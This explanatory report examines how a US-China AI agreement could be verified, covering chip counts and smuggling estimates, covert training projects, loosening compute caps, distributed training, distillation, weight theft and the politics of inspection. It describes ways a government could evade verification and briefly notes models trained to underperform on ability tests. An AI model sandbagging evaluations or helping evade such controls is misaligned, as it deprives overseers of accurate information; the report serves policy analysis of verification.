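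They think monitoring equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Their most favourable assessment of data-centre rules assumes five years of serious work. They leave open the cost of the networking approach. Cankaya's target is for the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that developing a demonstration unit would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

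IFP recommends that American companies, philanthropists and the government jointly build a pilot data centre that inspectors could fully verify. The centre would run frontier AI at an acceptable cost while intelligence agencies tried to evade the checks. IFP expects that getting this right will take a series of pilots. It also proposes a contest in which teams would receive small clusters, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. Such a contest would provide much better evidence than a demonstration among cooperating parties.

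According to IFP, governments that wanted an agreement before any of this was ready would probably have to carry out large, intrusive inspections or shut data centres down. Confirming that a data centre is switched off is much easier than establishing what it is computing, so the first enforceable agreement might have to stop far more activity than either government considers dangerous.

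## Could a government hide enough chips to matter?

Inspectors could check every declared data centre perfectly and still miss a forbidden training run elsewhere. A covert project, meaning a hidden programme that breaks the agreed limit, would need many AI chips and the electricity to run them. The other government could account for every chip from the factory to the data centre and investigate any that were missing. It could also search for the hidden site using satellite images, heat, electricity use, purchases and informants.

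### Counting chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour both counting chips and looking for data centres, but expect counting chips to be more reliable. They think secret data centres may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which chips in several places work on the same model, so a country could train a large model without an enormous building for inspectors to find. Chips are more closely tied to the activity that an agreement would limit, since many data centres contain nothing that could train a frontier model, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

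Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI hardware, follows three components that the leading chip designers need: advanced silicon wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC in Taiwan makes the wafers, which carry the circuits, and does the packaging, which joins the pieces of silicon to stacks of memory. The memory supplies data quickly enough to keep the processor busy. A factory can't finish more chips than it has memory for, so inspectors could check the count of one component against another.

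Chip accounting starts with a complete count of existing chips and a record of new ones as they leave the factory. Cameras and repeat visits would then confirm that the chips had stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart think these physical inspections could begin immediately. A later method would locate each chip by having it answer signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. Governments might prefer this method to having a foreign inspector in the building because it would reveal only a chip's general location, but it would probably require more secure chips than those in use today.

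For new chips, the count would be fairly easy. But millions of chips left the factory before anyone was keeping a register.

### How many chips are there already?

At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world stock of about 20 million. Google and four other American companies owned more than 70% of that stock, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

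The stock has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. With those shares, the United States would have around 36 million H100-equivalents and China around 5 million. Both numbers are extrapolations and could easily be wrong by millions.

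Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the Chinese stock. The United States has restricted exports of all advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips reported missing from the legal supply chain in indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling. It also estimated how much the dealers who resell smuggled chips inside China were selling. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The similarity of the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about what went unseen. For the first, Epoch AI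 assumed that the public record captured between 10% and 80% of the diverted computing power, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and the missing Megaspeed processors may not have gone to China. Still, a single undiscovered case of similar size would change the total considerably.

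Megaspeed is a small example of chip accounting, since the evidence is a gap between deliveries and machines on site. Trade statistics can reveal similar gaps between countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI finds this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Individual shipping records are more specific but reveal much less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over about three years. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

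If an agreement began with numbers like these, China could leave half a million chips out of its declaration and the declared total would still fall well within American estimates. The Chinese government might not have a full list either. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and in 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on more than 70 distributors, many handling a few dozen chips a month. Inspectors who later found undeclared chips would have to work out whether officials had hidden them or never knew they existed.

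American intelligence agencies may know more than the public estimates suggest. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, calls for rules requiring companies to identify their customers and expresses the hope that Washington already has a credible secret estimate.

### Chips made in China

Customs records don't cover chips that are made and used in China. Americans would need access to Chinese factories to count these chips directly, but China makes relatively few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes an even wider gap. Even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as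 Nvidia.

High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, though Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories improve. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2026, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. A covert project in the next few years would therefore probably depend on chips that already exist or that came from abroad. Inspectors could learn a lot by counting memory as well as finished chips.

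American export controls both help and hinder chip accounting. Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also give smugglers a market and encourage China to make its own chips. By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, because official Nvidia exports had paused. Legal exports would be much easier to trace, since the manufacturer records the first buyer, but they could be very large. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

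China would have more chips to verify in the United States than the United States would in China, although most discussion of hidden chips is about China. By the estimates above, if inspectors failed to account for 1% of the chips in each country, about 50,000 would be missing in China and 360,000 in the United States. A treaty that allowed the same percentage for both would therefore let the United States hide about seven times as many chips.

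### What can a search find?

Each government could begin searching for hidden chips without the other's permission, using its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. Arms-control negotiators call these tools "national technical means", and a state can use them to check a treaty without entering the other's territory.

Satellite images show large data centres well. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres can show the data halls, substations, rows of backup generators and much of the cooling equipment. Repeated images show the progress of construction. At two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, the images did not match what companies had announced. Government satellites can presumably produce better images.

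But images don't show the chips inside a building. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists thinks images still support broad estimates of capacity, but its study mostly concerns sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centres may occupy ordinary buildings in cities and lack the features that analysts look for.

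Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. It combines satellite images with a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips. The cooling equipment indicates how much heat the building has to lose, and therefore roughly how much electricity its computers use. The estimate is impressive for a site that Americans can't visit, but Huawei had disclosed information about Horinger, so it is better evidence that analysts can measure a known site than that they could find a secret one.

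Public catalogues of such sites are far from complete. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of existing AI supercomputers. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses Epoch AI's data treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Most of the missing machines were probably left out because their owners had not published enough for researchers to list them, not because they were secret. An undeclared site would be hard to find among so many unlisted ones. This is another argument for a complete register, because a site's absence from it would be suspicious in itself.

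*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers several other signs. Infrared sensors can pick up the heat from computing equipment. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspected money laundering. Electricity data can support a rough estimate of the FLOP a site has performed, though perhaps only well enough to detect large violations. Economists have used electricity data in a similar way, comparing China's power consumption with its reported growth to judge whether officials were exaggerating. As in that case, an odd figure would give the other government a reason to investigate, but it would not prove a violation.

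Informants can reveal what a building is for, which no sensor can do from outside. Contractors and local residents may notice something, as well as researchers. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. This is weak evidence that rewards would work under an arms agreement, because those informants reported a bank to their own government. A Chinese engineer would be reporting his government to a foreign one, and might never be able to use the reward.

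Several weak detection methods can work well together. Suppose that satellites, financial records and informants each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one method would expose it would be 78%. In practice it would be lower, because a government that carefully hid one kind of evidence would probably hide the others carefully too.

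### The covert project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how large a hidden stock of chips could be under Plan A, its scenario for a US-China deal. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the other 1% would be about 2 million. Much of that would be harmless, but inspectors would have to confirm it.

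The group imagines a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal. It estimates that the effort could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range), or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The central estimate is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In the branch of the scenario that includes a covert project, the project has about 500,000.

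These figures are the group's best guesses. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard, since American officials might suspect a project long before they could prove it existed.

Half a million chips could do a lot. At 10^15 FLOP a second each and 40% use, they would perform:

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP a second

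Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The hidden chips would reach that total in about 29 days, and 1.5 million chips would take about ten days. The smaller stock would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half.

Developers use their chips for more than training runs, so it also helps to compare the hidden stock with a company's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, and that it used about half of the 2025 total for research and training. A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents and no customers to serve would have more than OpenAI's entire 2024 stock and nearly 60% of what OpenAI used for research and training in 2025.

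How much electricity such a project needed would depend on which chips it used. The table applies three published figures to 500,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate of the world's stock comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

| Basis for the conversion | Computing power and electricity | Electricity for 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
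| Huawei's chips at Horinger | 81,000 on 170 megawatts | About 1,050 megawatts |
| OpenAI in 2025 | 1.7 million on 1,900 megawatts | About 560 megawatts |
| World stock, January 2026 | More than 15 million on more than 10,000 megawatts | About 330 megawatts |

The middle figure is enough power for roughly 440,000 average American homes. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a project in 2029 might need less. A single site holding all the chips would have about six times Horinger's present computing power, and analysts would have a good chance of noticing its construction. They could be less confident of detecting the same number of chips spread across many sites, and an accurate chip count would help most in that case.

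### Would a hidden project keep up?

Defenders of Plan A reply that 500,000 chips would be only 0.25% of the world's stock of 200 million. In the scenario, companies use about half of that stock for AI research and development, so the open projects would have about 200 times as much computing power for research as the covert one. Since computing power is a main driver of progress, the covert project would keep falling further behind. This is partly why the planners want progress during the deal to come mostly from additional chips.

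Suppose the licensed companies trained a model on 10 million chips for 90 days. The covert project would need 1,800 days, or almost five years, to perform the same number of operations. By then the licensed companies would have much better models, and a rival that wanted a strategic lead would have gained little from cheating. This argument works well for an agreement that allows frontier models to keep improving.

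This argument is much less convincing for a full pause. If nobody else is training frontier models, a hidden project with 0.25% of the world's chips does all the frontier training. The same five years of work would bring it level with the best permitted model, and any further training would put it ahead. It could catch up much sooner by further training a model that existed when the pause began. A participant in an online discussion of Plan A made a similar point about a version of Plan S, the stricter alternative, that dismantled the chip supply chain. They said a project with 100,000 chips might gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but could gain a significant one if everyone else had stopped. At the rate used above, 100,000 chips would match Grok 4's training total in about five months.

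The planners also expect that inspectors would very likely detect a project with half a million chips at some stage, even if they missed the original diversion. In the scenario, better lie detectors and verification technology make both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. But nobody has demonstrated lie detectors that good, and a discovery in 2040 would come too late if the project had finished in 2031. In Gan's example, a rate of 0.19 findings a month would hold successful breakouts to 10% over a year. At that rate, inspectors would have about a one-in-six chance of discovering the project during a 29-day run. In practice they would have more than 29 days, because the project would first have to gather chips, prepare a site and run experiments.

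Another participant in the discussions of Plan A argued that a secret project's results would reveal it. To turn a secret model into military power, a government would probably have to build factories, robots and more chips, all of which other countries could see. That gives inspectors another chance to detect the project, although a government could use the model for cyberattacks without building new factories.

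## What AI progress would limits on computing miss?

A government could build stronger AI under a limit on computing without hiding any chips. Its researchers could find better training methods or collect better data. They could also train an existing model further, let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, or have AI do the research. None of these methods necessarily requires a training run above the limit.

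Analysts usually count better methods and better data together as algorithmic progress. They measure it by how much less compute a developer needs each year to train a model of the same ability. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a developer under a fixed cap in FLOP can train a model that would have needed three times as much compute a year earlier.

### How fast would a fixed cap loosen?

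The usual estimate of a threefold gain in training efficiency each year comes from a 2024 analysis of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024 at that rate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold. They used the results of 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To see how much ability compute buys by itself, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same methods. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, ability also rose by 0.297 units a year more than extra compute could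 explain. The yearly saving is therefore:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on the choice of Llama models. Llama 2 gives a fourfold saving and Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold saving, and the full range runs from no saving to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It measures how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute, by tracking the model that needed the least compute for each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. The compute required fell 16-fold a year by one method of averaging and about 60-fold by another. Catching up can be faster than leading because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs.

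But the estimates for individual levels of ability ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. A critic of the LessWrong version said that developers may tune newer models more closely to the tests, and that some newer models make up for less training compute by using more for each answer. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of tenfold for all training, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Several other estimates are around three- or fourfold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things, so their similarity only weakly confirms them.

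The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly saving | What it covers | What 10^24 FLOP could replace after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP (27 times the cap) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | Ability of leading models on tests | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP (216 times) |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10-fold | All training | 10^27 FLOP (1,000 times) |
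| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Matching an existing model | 4 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP |

The last row describes followers matching models that others have already built, so it is more relevant to how long a cap would keep existing abilities out of reach than to progress at the frontier. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Starting from the methods of 2025, a developer could match it within the cap after about 5.7 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, 3.5 years at sixfold, or just over two years at 20-fold.

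The most capable models would also keep improving under a cap. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 units of ability a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, even if training compute stayed the same. Leading models have recently gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress under a cap might therefore continue at more than half its recent pace, although the range means it could be much slower than that or nearly as fast as it has been.

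### Would a cap slow the research too?

These projections assume that methods would improve just as quickly if developers could no longer enlarge training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a good reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations and found that most cut the compute needed by less than half. These savings changed little with the size of the training run.

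Two innovations mattered much more, and their benefits grew with compute. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimate a total compute saving of 3,360-fold since 2012. The two innovations account for 88% of that saving, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold.

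Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as developers buy more chips. Under a fixed cap, the transformer's advantage would stop growing, and further progress would depend on new discoveries. These discoveries might also be harder to make, since researchers can't always recognise a good method from a small experiment. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

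But the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while frontier models have many billions. Epoch AI notes that the projections extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. It adds that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily.

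Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, support the emphasis on data. They compared the model designs and training data of 2019 with those of recent years and found that the newer data brought larger gains than the newer designs. The early data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Newer collections draw on the whole internet, with a trained program selecting text likely to improve a model. But they call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered little.

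A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would also leave researchers room to experiment, since it is nearly 80 times the run size that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent 2023. The cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. A limit on the total number of chips should slow progress more, because researchers could then run only fewer and smaller experiments.

### Progress without a large training run

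Further training can improve an old model at a small fraction of the original cost. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual techniques of this kind can improve a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by 5 to 30. Training models to reason step by step improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. An agreement that covered only new models would miss these gains, so the MIRI draft limits further training separately.

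Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. Their scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time the length of the chain doubles. A limit on training doesn't count this compute. The cost rises quickly, so few customers would pay for very long chains, but a government might pay to solve an important military or scientific problem.

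AI research is one such problem, and it could make the gap in a training limit self-reinforcing. A data centre could use a permitted model to design better training methods without breaking the agreement. IFP reports an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which the company's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, compared with 23% for two human researchers. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

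The evidence that this is already speeding up progress is mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Whether AI research could run away depends largely on how much more efficient methods become when the total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of improvement can arrive faster than the last. Some existing estimates are above that threshold and others are below it. According to Epoch AI's article, a shortage of compute would probably prevent a runaway. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would only slow a runaway down.

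Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. They therefore want a halt before models can contribute much to that research. In August 2025 they saw no clear sign that existing models could contribute much, but the Anthropic results make that assessment look doubtful. Amodei's proposed waiting period would keep each new frontier model out of such research for a few months at most.

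### Could developers spread training over many sites?

A limit on the size of a training run applies to all the computing used, wherever it happens, but inspectors may see only part of it. In distributed training, each site can train its own copy of the model on different data for a while. The sites then combine their changes and continue training from the result. They exchange updates far less often than chips in a single data centre do, so slower connections are enough.

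This makes small clusters more dangerous. One cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves undeclared, would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred of them together could reach it in about a week if splitting the work wasted no computing. In practice, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes some computing, but even at half the efficiency the run would take only about two weeks.

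The draft would forbid such links and ban research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities. An inspector would need to know that scattered machines were working on the same model. Their internet traffic might reveal this, but only if someone were monitoring the right machines, and machines that exchanged data less often would leave less traffic to find.

### How would knowledge reach a rival?

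A country can benefit from methods discovered elsewhere, because researchers publish papers and change employers. Developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Even from the news that a company has achieved something, its rivals learn that the attempt is worth making.

Distillation can transfer ability with very little compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on a larger one's outputs, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. If a treaty also counted only the smaller model's training run, a model could be far more capable than its declared FLOP suggested.

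The White House alleged distillation in April 2026 but did not accuse the Chinese government of it, so a promise binding only the two governments might not have covered it. Each government would also have to police its own companies. American companies can look for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts sending similar questions, but ordinary businesses also send models large numbers of questions. IFP wants federal agencies and Congress to help companies counter distillation.

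Stealing a model's weights requires no training run, so even a perfect register of training runs would not reveal it. IFP recommends that the government develop common standards for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

Distillation and theft mostly help the country that is behind catch up, because neither by itself produces a model better than the original. They can still weaken an agreement. In Gan's example, the follower made most of its early progress by copying, so better protection against copying would give the leader more time to discover cheating. It would also make an agreement less attractive to China, which would lose a cheap way to close the gap.

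### What would the remedies require inspectors to know?

**Falling thresholds.** To keep the AI ability allowed under a cap of 10^24 FLOP constant for three years, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 if methods improved threefold a year, or 4.6 × 10^21 if they improved sixfold. The second figure is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any approval. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors would also have to watch for smaller clusters, with the size threshold falling at the same rate. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall below a single chip within three years, even if methods improved only threefold a year. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

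Setting the right threshold would also require knowing how good the best methods are, including secret ones. A developer with a much better method would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

**Tests of ability** avoid this problem, but inspectors would need the finished model and confidence that nobody had trained it to underperform. Results from many models could also warn the governments that progress was speeding up. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, which would leave time to respond in Gan's main example. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and it can't assess models that developers never submit for testing.

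**A ban on research** would deal with the cause, but inspectors would need to know what people were working on and why. The MIRI draft would divide risky research into two classes, one that governments monitor and one that they forbid. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

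Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They suggest paying displaced researchers to do other work. A programme founded in 1994 did this for Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. That precedent is encouraging for former employees who need a job, but less so for researchers whose government already employs them on a secret project.

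A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a lot of electricity. But a research experiment of 10^18 FLOP, about the largest size in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, would take one H100 around 40 minutes at 40% of its rated speed. A researcher could run it and do permitted work on the same machine that afternoon. If AI did the research, inspectors might have nobody to interview and would have to examine what the model had been asked to do.

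Inspectors would have a better chance of catching banned research if developers needed large runs to show that new methods work. A forbidden method would then have to appear in a run that inspectors could see. The MIRI draft would treat an unfamiliar method in a monitored run as evidence of banned research, but an inspector would have to understand the code well enough to recognise the method.

**Full openness of research** would let many more people check for violations. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, outsiders could see the training code, model designs and experimental results available to any AI researcher, and could run the same experiments. Customer data and model weights would stay protected. A METR employee writing on Planned Obsolescence argues that checking compliance would then be almost trivial, because researchers at rival companies could spot a violation and point it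 out immediately.

Current practice is far from this, according to the same writer. When METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to decide in advance what to ask and show why each question was relevant. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see all of them. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the plans.

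Openness would require companies to give up valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead. Inspectors would also learn only about research that people had disclosed. A covert project could publish nothing, use everyone else's methods, and so need fewer hidden chips each year.

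## Why would each government resist being inspected?

An inspector who learns enough to judge whether a data centre complies with the rules will usually learn other things about it, some of them useful in a war. The same difficulty helps explain why the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish these from earthquakes, so a full ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. Early that year Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, though they disagreed about other matters too. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government had decided how much doubt it could tolerate, knowing that every visit was also a chance to spy.

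### How much must inspections reveal, and how much is too much?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory that states refuse unrestricted inspection because inspectors who could verify compliance would also see how to attack them. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could usually save money by agreeing not to build up further. The familiar explanation for why they don't is that each fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

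In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and the watching state detects an attempt with probability τ. S is the total value that the agreement saves the two states, and therefore the most that one could offer the other for complying. G is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one who had been caught. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, the arming state can be persuaded to comply only if:

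[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheating government could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. A government that cheats successfully also loses the reward, because its new weapons become known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

With the invented values S = 1, G = 6 and k = 0.05, inspections must detect at least 21% of attempts if each has a 5% chance of success, and at least 50% if each has a 10% chance. This minimum is the transparency requirement. Coe and Vaynman call the maximum the security requirement. Suppose that inspections able to detect more than 35% of attempts would expose so much that the watching state would do better to attack or start an arms race than to keep the agreement. Any level between 21% and 35% would then work if the chance of success were 5%. If it were 10%, no level would work and the two states would never reach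 an agreement, even if the state refusing inspection had nothing illegal to hide.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however great the temptation to cheat. This result depends partly on their assumption that the cost of inspections is trivial compared with that of an arms race. In Gan's example of an AI pause, by contrast, monitoring was expensive enough to end the agreement by itself. A leading state that had paused would also need time to restart, so it could end up worse off than with no agreement even if it discovered cheating on the first day. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their main results to two states that can both arm, which is closer to the situation of the US and China.

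The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits and what else is nearby. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning nuclear material into a bomb is quicker and could happen at any of many military bases, where it would look like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where explosives tests had reportedly taken place.

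### The evidence from Iraq and the 1930s

Iraq is a strong example of how fear for a regime's survival can lead it to resist inspection. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing United Nations inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his security.

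A government may resist inspection to hide a weakness, which it may guard as carefully as a new weapon. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but never their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies could watch the work. But an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". If inspectors revealed this, France would stop believing that Britain could defend it against Germany.

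A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but would also reveal more American secrets. Most later arms control agreements covered weapons that satellites could count.

This is good evidence that the trade-off is real and that leaders act on it, but weaker evidence that it is the main reason for arms races. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of this arming an agreement on inspection would have prevented. The Iraqi case also fits the model imperfectly, because the model assumes that both sides know the stakes. American officials mostly failed to see that Saddam feared for his life, and they took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Their suspicion had some basis, since he planned to resume the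 programmes once sanctions ended.

The severity of the trade-off is also partly a matter of opinion. Soviet leaders accepted on-site inspection in the 1980s after deciding that their generals' secrecy mostly protected incompetence. Politics can change such a judgement quickly. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary from New Books Network, an academic podcast publisher.

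### What could an AI inspector learn?

Technologies differ in how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and in how deeply the military use is embedded in ordinary industry. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), as summarised by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the first determines how much inspectors need to see, and the second how many unrelated secrets they will see in the process. A missile silo is easy to inspect on both counts, whereas a fermenter is hard because it might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it sits in a factory full of commercial secrets.

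Daley places a large cluster of AI chips between the two. It is easy to find, but the same machines may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and an army. The table lists what inspectors might learn there.

| Information | How inspectors could get it | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Access to the machines, or a monitoring device altered for spying | China, while American models are better |
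| Training methods | Reading training code, or timing a company's experiments | The country behind, at present China |
| Chip numbers and breakdowns | Registers and records of use | The United States, about Chinese shortages; China, about how fast America could expand |
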